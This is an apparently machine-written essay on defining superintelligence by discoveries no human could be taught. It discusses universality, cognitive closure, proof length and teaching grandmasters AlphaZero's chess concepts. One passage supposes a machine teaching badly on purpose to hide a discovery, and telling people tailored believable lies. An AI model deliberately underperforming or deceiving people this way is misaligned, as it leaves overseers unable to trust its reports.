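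The result must be correct. Otherwise, a machine that printed nonsense would qualify, since nobody can be taught to understand nonsense. The result must also have an explanation. Some correct results may have none, and if they counted, an endgame table might already qualify as superintelligent. One way to exclude them is to require the machine to pass T itself. For a theorem, the machine might identify unnecessary assumptions and prove the result again without them. A computer could check the new proofs even if no person could follow them.

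Suppose a machine proves a theorem in algebra and writes a course on the proof. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, confirms that the theorem is correct. Two hundred doctoral students take the course for six years, and all fail the examination. Thirty leading mathematicians keep trying, and after 25 years one of them passes, but only with the help of an AI tutor. This mathematician can explain why the theorem holds and use the idea elsewhere, but cannot reproduce some enormous calculations in the middle of the proof.

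Whether the theorem makes the machine superintelligent depends on the choices. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others at the setting in the last column.

| Choice | Machine is superintelligent | Machine is not superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only doctoral students count | Everyone counts |
| Time | 10 years | A lifetime |
| Aids | No AI tutor | AI tutor allowed while learning |
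| Test | Reproduce every detail | Explain, apply and say when it fails |

#### Which people

The definition says no *human* could be taught the discovery, so one person learning it should be enough to rule it out. Oddly, if the one mathematician who learned the theorem had gone into banking instead, the machine would have counted as superintelligent, even though the machine and the theorem would have been the same. We can avoid this by letting P include everyone who could be born with an ordinary human brain, but then nobody can test most of the people in P.

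Yampolskiy expects that no human could understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. This limit is not very useful, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and we have no independent way to tell that a concept requires a score of 250.

#### How long

Conitzer gives two natural budgets in describing a possibility called "not much further to go". Here, AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI, or as well as people could understand it after working together for a few generations. Such AI would be smarter than us, but the gap would be smaller than the one between us and ants.

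Under both budgets, a student gets at most one lifetime, but a budget of several generations gives the teachers longer to prepare. The first researchers may spend their careers finding better notation and simpler special cases, which their successors can build on. B should therefore have separate limits on how long a person studies and how long people spend developing the course.

If B has no limits, the answer depends on *universality*, the claim that human minds can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. Yampolskiy allows that people with infinite time might keep up with a superintelligence in theory, but thinks they would fail in practice.

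#### With what aids

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun of something no human could learn. Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserts a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, even though the signals would contain the same information as before.

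A second device that put the signals back in order would solve the problem. Good teaching often does something similar by turning a pattern that nobody can grasp into one that people handle easily, such as a picture. If an AI tutor could do that for a discovery, it would be strange to say that the student hadn't learned it. An implant that did the reasoning for the student would be different. Conitzer rules this out with a "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, under which people may talk to an AI as a tool but their brains stay roughly as they are today. The definition can also require that the tutor be switched off during the examination.

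#### Judged by what test

Yampolskiy's standard, complete understanding of a fully accurate explanation, is extremely strict. An example in the 2019 paper is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation with only the two most important reasons leaves out 98 others that might have changed the decision. An explanation that lists every fact and every number inside the network is accurate, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

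If this is T, a bank's mortgage software might already be superintelligent. The test used so far is whether people can explain why something holds, apply it and tell when it would fail. They can pass this test while leaving out details. That seems right, since biologists understand how a heart pumps blood without tracking every molecule in it.

#### Whether one discovery is enough

*Human ≠ AGI* also lists abilities that narrow systems had by 2020 but that, according to Yampolskiy, no person without a computer could learn. They include working out passwords from the sound of typing, and identifying people's age, sex and smoking status from retinal images. These are better described as skills than as discoveries. A doctor can understand that smoking leaves traces in the retina without being able to see them, just as a deaf person can understand acoustics. If these abilities did count as discoveries,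 savant software, to use Sotos's word, would have met the understanding definition years ago.

Even if we exclude skills, the algebra program from earlier would qualify because of one unteachable theorem. Anyone who finds that absurd can require unteachable discoveries in many fields, or require the system to meet the capability definition as well. Requiring such discoveries in every field would be too strict. According to the entry on strong uncontainability, nothing could outwit us at tic-tac-toe, where people already know everything there is to know. Combining the discovery requirement with the capability definition is the most plausible option and best fits Conitzer's usage, since the AI in Conitzer's analogy far exceeds us "across the board". It also gives up some of the original idea, because a machine could then make discoveries that nobody would ever understand and still not be superintelligent.

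#### Making it a matter of degree

We can turn the definition into a scale by ranking discoveries by the smallest budget with which anyone has passed the test. One discovery might take a weekend to learn, another a university degree and another most of a lifetime. Yampolskiy quotes a similar proposal by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues to use the time people spend inspecting a computer program as a rough measure of how hard it is to understand. If a machine's discoveries took longer to learn every year, people could see it approaching the threshold.

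### The case for an understanding threshold

The main attraction of the understanding definition is that it marks a difference in kind. Faster research lets people learn something sooner, but they can never learn an unteachable discovery. This difference matters in practice. Conitzer says that under the "not much further to go" scenario, people "could still usefully weigh in on decisions" with a lot of effort and help. The ants could not weigh in on whether to use the antifungal and had to depend on the humans having their interests at heart.

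Choosing a budget makes this difference less sharp. If B is 80 years of study, a theorem that takes 79 years is teachable and one that takes 81 is not, and it's hard to see why those two years should matter. A defender can reply that many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. The exact budget doesn't matter for a chimpanzee learning about air conditioners, and it wouldn't matter for us if a machine's discoveries were as far beyond us.

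Another argument for this definition is that its threshold stays nearly fixed. Other capability standards shift as tools improve and as people change what they count as "real intelligence", a habit that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has described, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The human brain changes much more slowly, so what people could learn from the best possible teaching should stay about the same for a very long time.

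But this works only if B allows the best possible teaching. If it allows only the teaching available at the time, the threshold moves whenever AI tutors improve, and the theorem that took 25 years to learn might take five with a later tutor. A fixed date would stop the threshold from moving, as 2010 did for the DeepMind standard, but the verdict would then depend on how good tutors were in an arbitrary year. Allowing the best possible teaching gives the most stable version of the definition, but it is also the hardest to apply because nobody can run the best possible course.

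A third argument concerns the word itself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). If the term covers everything people used to call AI, it presumably includes spam filters. A commenter in *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?* discusses a different dilution, in which people use the word to hype AI that is roughly at the human level but uneven. The commenter sees the proposal under discussion as a retreat to a more specific term instead of a fight over the old one.

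The weakest of the three arguments for this definition is that "super" should mean more than faster or cheaper, and that discoveries people cannot learn are a natural place to draw the line. A general machine that was only fast and cheap would resemble an enormous university, and Bostrom's 1997 definition did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence. But the capability definition already excludes spam filters, Bostrom's later scheme counts speed alone as a form of superintelligence, and a new word would make the distinction with less confusion.

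### Whether a better teacher might succeed

An obvious objection is that nobody could ever show that a discovery was unteachable. A failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was bad, and the word "every" in the definition covers even courses that nobody has thought of.

This objection concerns how we would apply the definition, not whether it makes sense. Biologists have the same problem with extinct species. They thought the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out with the dinosaurs until a fishing boat caught one in 1938. "Extinct" had a clear meaning throughout, and the biologists were wrong about the coelacanth. If a better teacher succeeded after fifty years of failures, we would likewise conclude that the discovery had been teachable all along.

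In some cases it might be possible to prove that no human could be taught a discovery. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people can process a task and showing that they could not learn it even in a 120-year lifetime. For example, a person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 10.5 billion words in 120 years. If every adequate explanation of a discovery were longer than that, nobody could finish one.

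The difficulty is showing that no shorter explanation exists. Yampolskiy uses a counting argument from data compression to show that some things cannot be shortened. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. Any scheme that shortened all eight would give at least two of them the same abbreviation, so nobody could tell which was meant. The same holds at every length, so some very long strings have no shorter description.

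This proves that such strings exist, but it doesn't show whether a particular discovery is like them, and no general method can find the shortest description of every string. Reproducing something in full is also different from understanding it. Anyone can understand why shuffling a billion cards makes their order unpredictable, even though nobody can memorise that order.

Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If explanations are like proofs, some of an AI's decisions would have no explanation. But a machine limited to the same rules couldn't prove those statements either, so the theorem doesn't show a difference between what machines and people can understand.

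Without a proof, we would have to rely on evidence such as failed attempts to teach the discovery. Suppose we initially think a discovery is as likely to be teachable as not, and that each serious attempt to teach a teachable discovery has a 20% chance of success. If the discovery is teachable, the chance that ten attempts would all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so after ten failures we should be about 90% confident that it is unteachable. After twenty, we should be about 99% confident. Someone who strongly believed in universality and initially gave unteachability a 1% chance would be only about 9% confident after ten failures.

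These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, which they would not be if all the teachers had read the same textbooks and made the same mistake. Ten failures with variations on one bad course would be little more evidence than one failure. The evidence would be stronger if the same teachers had succeeded with other discoveries whose proofs were just as long, or if students learned simplified versions up to a certain point and then stopped making progress whatever anyone tried.

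Conitzer offers quantum physics as some evidence that people are near their limits, because a century after its development they still have no good intuitive understanding of it. But students learn to use it, apply it to new problems and say where it stops working. It is more debatable whether they can explain why it holds, so the example mostly shows how much depends on T.

If people fail to learn a discovery from the machine's own lessons, that may be poor evidence that no human could be taught it, because the machine might teach badly on purpose to keep the discovery to itself. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tell people highly believable lies tailored to what it knew about them. Failure would be stronger evidence if mathematicians and unrelated AI tutors had worked from the checked proof without the machine's help.

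## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

In the earlier example, an observer who strongly believed in universality, the view that people can understand anything that can be understood, still thought the discovery was probably teachable after ten failed lessons. Whether that conclusion was reasonable depends largely on whether the observer had good reasons for believing in universality.

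### The argument that people can understand everything

The best-known defence of universality is *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing. It responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In passages reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can compensate, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no tool could compensate, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He says that anyone who accepts a realm only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the Greek myths.

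Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other, though perhaps slowly. In his view, human brains have such a set, so they can think anything that an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can remove those limitations. The claim that computers can imitate each other is well established. In 1936, Turing described a single machine that could carry out the instructions for any other. The same principle lets one laptop run both a chess engine and a spreadsheet.

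Hassabis's claim that the brain could learn anything computable relies on the same result. In a public argument with LeCun in December 2025, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said it was remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess. He also described brains as "approximate Turing Machines". The word "approximate" matters because a brain lacks the unlimited tape that Turing's machine can write on.

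However, Deutsch doesn't think computing is enough for understanding. He uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes people do this by making guesses and then criticising them, and he argues that anything that thinks must do so in fundamentally the same way. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". On this view, our ancestors reached universality in a single jump, and there is no higher level for a machine to reach. Deutsch assumes the single jump only tentatively, because nobody has a good account of how it happened.

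Number systems show what such a jump might look like. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get bigger. Ten digits can express every whole number if a digit's value depends on its position. A later system might be quicker to use, but it could not express any additional whole numbers.

Another version of the argument starts from working memory. The concepts that people fail to grasp seem to be those with too many parts to keep in mind at once, but people can write the parts down or group them. Yampolskiy estimates that short-term memory holds about seven items, but a person can give seven items one name and then think about seven such groups. Ten levels of grouping would cover 7¹⁰ parts, or about 280 million, without anyone having to consider more than seven at a time.

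People can understand something complex by grouping its parts if they can ignore what is inside each group while they think about the whole. A chemist can reason about a ring of carbon atoms without thinking about every electron in it. Grouping fails if every part affects every other part, because seven parts form 21 pairs but a thousand parts form 499,500. So if people can't understand some discovery, it is probably because nobody can break it into pieces, not just because it is big.

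In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Hassabis also gave an example from chess. He said that he could not come up with the moves that Kasparov or Carlsen would play against him, but that they could explain a move and he could understand it "post hoc". He hoped that AI systems could explain their reasoning to people in the same way. But Kasparov and Hassabis have the same kind of brain, and Hassabis was a very strong player as a child, so the example is weak evidence about explanations from a different kind of mind.

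### Computing is not enough for understanding

The argument from computers is weakest where it moves from imitating a thinker to thinking the same thoughts. One reader replying to the passages in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrated this with the Ackermann function, a rule that turns two whole numbers into a third. It starts with A(1, *n*) = *n* + 2, A(2, *n*) = 2*n* + 3 and A(3, *n*) = 2^(*n*+3) − 3. The values then grow so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

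A person with unlimited paper and time could in principle work out A(5, 5), but would not understand the answer any better afterwards. Someone who notices that each row comes from repeating the operation in the row before, so that adding becomes multiplying and multiplying becomes taking powers, understands a good deal about A(5, 5) without computing it. Computing a number is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it.

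Another reader imagined teaching group theory, a branch of algebra, and its uses in semiconductor physics to their kindergarten self. The child could have learned the operations of Boolean logic, which combine "true" and "false" and are the only operations a computer needs. So the child could have carried out every step of any computation. But the child would not have known what the steps were for, and could not have worked out a missing step after forgetting it, so they would fail the test of understanding used here.

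A defender of Deutsch replied in the same discussion that the book calls people universal *explainers*, which is different from calling brains universal computers. That seems a fair reading. But Turing's result is about computers, so it can't show that people are universal explainers. That claim needs its own evidence, and the main candidates are the success of science so far and Deutsch's charge that the alternative is supernatural.

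A related problem is whether a person who reasons with tools understands the result. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The remark is true, but when Einstein finished a calculation, the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them. If a computer did most of the reasoning and a person only carried results between its parts, the person would be like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but doesn't know the language. The reader with the kindergarten example accepted that new hardware, added to the brain slowly enough to become part of the mind, might let somebody understand anything. But that future person still could not come back and explain it to the present one, and under Conitzer's assumption of no cyborgs, only the present person counts.

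### Whether a result that nobody can explain to us could be intelligent

A bolder argument for universality is that the idea of intelligence beyond human understanding makes no sense. Intelligence involves understanding, solving problems and explaining how things are related. If a mathematician wrote a proof that no other mathematician could ever follow, we would not call it a superior proof, because the mathematician would have failed to communicate one. By the same reasoning, anything a machine produced but could not explain to people, even with unlimited time, would be closer to noise than to intelligence.

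This wrongly makes being explainable *to humans* part of what "intelligent" means. Suppose one machine proves a theorem and teaches the proof to another machine with a different design. The second machine finds an unnecessary assumption, removes it, and uses the idea to solve a problem in another field, while every human student fails to learn the proof. The explanation still worked for the second machine. The proof checker Lean could confirm that both proofs were correct, which would show that they weren't noise.

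Part of the argument still holds despite this objection. If a machine produced correct results but could not explain them to anyone, including other machines, it would be reasonable to doubt that it understood them. The precise form of the understanding definition already accounts for this doubt by requiring a result to have an explanation.

A more elaborate version holds that intelligence consists of a fixed set of basic operations, such as reinterpreting information or reallocating resources, which humans already have. Better hardware would run these operations faster but wouldn't add new ones. Someone who holds this view could ask doubters to name an operation missing from the list. But, as with Conitzer's missing examples, being unable to name one isn't evidence that none exists.

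### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure* in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never give it the concepts the theory requires. McGinn's example is a monkey, which could not form the concept of an electron however much time it had.

McGinn compares this with the limits of the senses. Our eyes cannot detect most of the electromagnetic spectrum, but nobody concludes that radio waves are unreal or miraculous. He also imagines a mind whose concepts are all copies of things it has perceived. It would see water freeze and iron rust and might well wonder why, but it could never think of atoms. The physical world would seem permanently mysterious to it, although nothing in the world would be mysterious in itself.

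Monkeys can't understand electrons, but that doesn't make electrons supernatural, and a law of nature that we couldn't understand would be no different. This is a good answer to Deutsch's charge that claims about things beyond human understanding appeal to the supernatural. His complaint that such claims are arbitrary is stronger. Anyone stuck on a problem can say that the answer is beyond human minds, and a scientist who believed this would stop looking. That is a good reason to keep working on any particular problem, but it doesn't show that every problem has an answer we can understand.

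McGinn thinks the question of how the brain produces consciousness is a real case of closure. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. We could look for this property through introspection, but that makes us aware of pain or the colour red without showing how either depends on the brain. We could instead study the brain from outside, but McGinn argues that this leads only to more physical properties, which never seem to be the right kind to explain an experience.

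McGinn also argues that at least part of a complete theory of consciousness must be beyond our understanding. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. He argues that we could not understand this explanation without grasping what the experience is like, which we cannot do because we have never had it.

If McGinn is right, a machine that worked out the theory would have made an unteachable discovery. But his case is far from conclusive. He calls a long record of failure on a problem "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and admits that John Locke, who expected the true science of matter to remain forever beyond us, seems to have been wrong. The argument about bats also assumes that people cannot understand how an experience arises unless they can imagine having it. A person born blind can learn a great deal about how the brain processes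 colour, but philosophers disagree about whether a complete theory would still be missing something essential.

In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn considers minds that can't even ask the right question. Examples are hard to give here too, but he suggests we might be like children who ask "Why doesn't Tuesday follow Sunday?" without realising anything is wrong with the question. In that case people would not notice the limit, and would think they were making progress on a slightly different problem.

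### Problems and mysteries

McGinn took part of his view from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1975 distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. Other philosophers call this outlook "mysterianism". In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky says "truism" would be a better name, because the view follows from the fact that humans are animals. The genes that allow us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and Chomsky sees no reason why minds should be different.

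He gives the example of rats in a prime number maze, where a rat might have to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, and so on. Rats never learn to do this, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a prime number. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot match without instruments.

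The rats are a stronger example than the bees, because nobody can explain prime numbers to a rat, whereas navigating is a skill and people can study how bees do it.

The argument from biology also has a gap, because a thing can have a definite structure and still have an unlimited range. A laptop has a fixed design, but it can run programs that its designers never thought of. Similarly, a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules produce infinitely many sentences. Chomsky begins the same lecture by praising Descartes for recognising that people use language in ways that are "innovative without bounds".

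An unlimited range can still leave things out. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, but none of them is odd. Ten digits can express every whole number, but they can't express one third until somebody adds a notation for fractions, and a person who knew only whole numbers might not notice that anything was missing. So neither the biology of the brain nor the openness of human language and thought proves whether there are truths we can't understand.

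Chomsky also draws evidence from the history of science. Galileo and his successors thought that people understood something in nature only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts pushing directly on other parts. But Newton's gravity acts across empty space, with nothing pushing on anything. Newton called this an absurdity that no competent thinker could believe, and he spent years looking for a way around it without finding one. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

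If so, people ran into a limit more than three centuries ago and got used to it. But this depends on keeping Galileo's standard. A physics student today can explain an orbit using Newton's law, apply the law to a new moon, and say where it fails and Einstein's theory is needed. By the test used here, the student understands orbits, although Galileo might have said that the student could only calculate them. Galileo's standard may also have been a mistake, a habit that came from handling levers and gears, and physicists may have come to understand more by giving it up.

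### Where universality would begin

If the human brain is universal and a chimpanzee's is not, universality should begin at some point. People differ greatly in what they manage to learn. Suppose someone with an IQ of 70 could not understand quantum physics even with unlimited time, but someone with an IQ of 80 or 90 could. It is then fair to ask what the extra ten or twenty points added, and why another fifty points beyond the human range would add only speed.

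A defender of human universality can say that everyone is able to understand anything that can be understood, and that slower learners just need more time. This predicts that somebody who fails calculus after one year should be able to pass after ten, or a hundred. Teachers sometimes see slower students succeed with more time. But many people stop making progress long before they run out of time, and it is hard to know whether the cause is ability, interest, health or poor teaching.

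A defender could also say that only some people are universal. That would be enough to defeat the understanding definition, since only one person has to learn each discovery. But an ordinary human brain would then not be enough for universality, which would depend on differences between human brains that are tiny compared with the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's. It would be a strange coincidence if the last difference that affects what a brain can understand fell within the human range.

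This is harder to dismiss than another common version of the objection, in which we ask whether an ordinary person with eternal youth and a good library would ever come up with quantum physics. That version is about whether the person could discover quantum physics, not whether they could be taught it.

A chimpanzee might also have argued for its own universality. Comparing itself with ants, it might have wrongly concluded that it had already made the last important jump, since it could use tools, plan ahead and learn from its companions, and could think of nothing that it was unable to think about.

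One reply is that no chimpanzee could make this argument, whereas people can state it, learn what a universal computer is and build one. An ant's nervous system might count as a universal computer on some technical definition, but nobody can teach an ant to use it as one. This difference gives some reason to think that the step from humans to superintelligence would not resemble the step from chimpanzees to humans. But the fact that people can do something chimpanzees cannot doesn't show that no further abilities are possible. If a person argues that they can't think of anything they couldn't understand, the argument is as weak as it would be from a chimpanzee.

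### Yampolskiy's argument from classes of automata

Yampolskiy argues that people could not understand some of a superintelligence's explanations, by comparing kinds of computing machine. The simplest kind, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether every opening bracket in a long formula has a closing partner. It can keep track of a few open brackets, but it loses count when more than ten are open. If we give it a pile of counters, it can add one to the pile for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket, so it can check a formula of any length.

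Chomsky arranged abstract computing machines into a hierarchy of classes in 1956, with Turing machines at the top. Each class can recognise patterns that the class below it cannot. Yampolskiy argues that people and a superintelligence would in practice belong to different classes, so people would similarly fail to understand some of its explanations.

Yampolskiy concedes that people with infinite time might keep up, which greatly weakens the comparison. An automaton with ten states will never match brackets in every formula, however long it runs, but a person who loses count can use pencil and paper. A real computer's memory is also finite, so a superintelligence would not have the unlimited counters that separate one class from the next. The remaining difference is one of quantity, as in Yampolskiy's example of a machine that could hold a trillion items in short-term memory where a person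 holds seven.

A difference that large could matter greatly, especially for a discovery that nobody can break into smaller groups. But the hierarchy does not show that such discoveries exist. Recognising patterns is also a kind of computation, so the argument has the same weakness as Deutsch's: being able to compute something is neither enough for understanding it nor, as A(5, 5) shows, necessary.

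Yampolskiy also argues that humans cannot fully understand a mind with more possible states than their own, because a human mind has only a finite number of them. This argument again relies on the strict standard of complete understanding, by which biologists would not understand the heart.

### Explanations too long for a lifetime

The clearest limit on human understanding is time. The earlier reading limit of 10.5 billion words was generous. A person reading at the same 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over fifty years would read about 2.2 billion words, or 22,000 books of 100,000 words each.

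Few people can read mathematics at 250 words a minute. At an hour a page, the same fifty years would be enough for about 146,000 pages, well over the length of the longest proofs people have written. The classification of finite simple groups, which sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry into families, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. Reading 10,000 pages at that rate would take about three and a half years.

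Computers have produced proofs far longer than anyone could read in a lifetime. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² are all the same colour. This can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The proof took up 200 terabytes. At six bytes to a word, that is about 33 trillion words, or 15,000 reading lifetimes.

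But this doesn't make the result an unteachable discovery. The proof works through an enormous number of cases, and there may be no deeper reason why the limit is 7,824. If so, there is no explanation that people are failing to understand. If there is a deeper reason, it may be short enough to teach.

#### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced his speed-up theorem, which is about the lengths of proofs. It concerns statements that have proofs, unlike the incompleteness theorem, which Yampolskiy uses. It shows that some short true statements have only enormously long proofs in a given system of axioms, and that some of these have much shorter proofs in a stronger system.

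An example shows how this works. Take a formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and assume that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Using a technique of Gödel's, we can write a sentence about whole numbers that amounts to the following:

"This sentence has no proof in the system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Suppose the sentence had a proof that short. Then it would be false, and the system could prove it false by checking that the short proof was valid. The system would have proved both the sentence and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do. So there is no such short proof, and the sentence is true.

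The system can also prove the sentence, by checking each of the finitely many strings with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. Since the sentence is true, every proof of it in the system must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

Using a larger number makes the shortest proof even longer while hardly lengthening the sentence. No formula that a computer could evaluate gives a maximum length for the shortest proof of a theorem with a given number of symbols. If one did, a computer could check every string up to that length to find out whether a statement had a proof, but Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no program can do this for every statement.

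A reader who followed the few short paragraphs above now understands why the sentence is true, so this example doesn't show that some truths are beyond us. The explanation was short because it assumed that the system is consistent, which the system cannot prove about itself, by another of Gödel's theorems. If we add that assumption as a new axiom, the proof shrinks from more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols to a length a person could read, which is the "speed-up". A person who finds a proof hopelessly long may therefore be missing one good idea that a teacher could supply.

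The stronger system has the same problem, though. We can write a similar sentence about its proofs, add another axiom to deal with that sentence, and so on without end. No single set of axioms that a computer could list will give short proofs of every short theorem. People would have to keep finding new assumptions and seeing why they should believe them. Universality requires that they could always do this, or at least that somebody could always teach them to, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they could.

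It also has little bearing on actual machines, since no machine could write out 10¹⁰⁰ symbols either. A machine could make an unteachable discovery of this kind only if the shortest explanation was too long for a human lifetime but short enough for the machine to find and use. Computers have already handled the 33 trillion words of the colouring proof, so the range above 2.2 billion words is wide, but nobody has shown that the shortest explanation of any discovery falls within it.

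### Limits in practice

Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree less than they seem to. Deutsch makes an exception for limits of speed and memory, and Yampolskiy expects those same limits to keep people from understanding some things. Both can accept that human understanding has limits in practice, even if it has none in principle.

They differ over what technology will do about those limits. Deutsch expects it to equalise people and machines, and thinks faster hardware will speed up human thought too. The Scientific American blog post *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* describes his broader hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible as "delusional thinking". Even if human minds had no limits, science could stall because experiments became too expensive. If Deutsch is right about technology, the people who kept up with the machines might have much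 longer lives and very different brains.

The understanding definition assumes ordinary brains and one lifetime of study, and universality doesn't guarantee that every discovery can be taught within those limits. So someone can accept Deutsch's claim about what people could understand in principle and still expect a machine to meet the definition.

McGinn and Chomsky believe in a stronger kind of limit, which no amount of time would remove. If people repeatedly failed to learn something only because the explanation was too long, better notation, AI tutors and longer lives might all help, but none of them would help a mind that could not form the necessary concepts. The arguments for this limit show that it is possible, and perhaps that it should not surprise us, but McGinn's one detailed example remains disputed.

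Suppose a machine makes a discovery whose shortest explanation takes 200 years to study. Deutsch could say that people are able to understand it, while Yampolskiy could say that they aren't. But as long as human brains and lifespans stayed as they are, both would predict that no student would finish studying the explanation.

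## What chess players have learned from machines

Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree about what people could learn from a superior mind. Chess players have had a limited version of that experience for about twenty years. Elo ratings measure people and chess engines on the same scale, and a larger gap means a more one-sided match. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives Stockfish 16 a rating of over 3550 and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, 2851. With a gap that large, Carlsen would have to play about a thousand games to have a chance of winning one.

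Players study with these engines all the time, so they have had plenty of chances to learn. But better play wouldn't prove that they had understood anything, because a player can also improve by memorising an engine's moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found many familiar human concepts in the system. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

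Each layer of AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, one of which produces 16,384 numbers for each position. They represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible lists, and the score measures how far a position lies in that direction.

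AlphaZero tries out many continuations before it moves. To find the weights, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with several it rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred one a higher score at every step, or a lower score if the plan was meant to prevent something. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

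Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, (4, 1, 6) after the preferred move and (4, 3, 2) after a rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give scores of 6 and 2, so the third number alone separates the two. With thousands of numbers, many sets of weights could separate two continuations by chance. Comparing several rejected continuations over many steps makes this less likely.

Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so they started with positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

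The first was for teachability. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's plan. They chose a less trained version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and checked whether it improved more than it would have from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. No people took part at this stage.

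The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept by combining the main directions found in AlphaZero's games, and then by combining those found in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

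More general evidence also suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In the network's layer with 16,384 numbers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's positions were not themselves more varied, so the difference seems to come from how the network represents them. This is only a rough indication, because a direction doesn't necessarily correspond to an idea.

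#### The lessons and the scores

The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept and wrote down their thinking. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or explained the concepts in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

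| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

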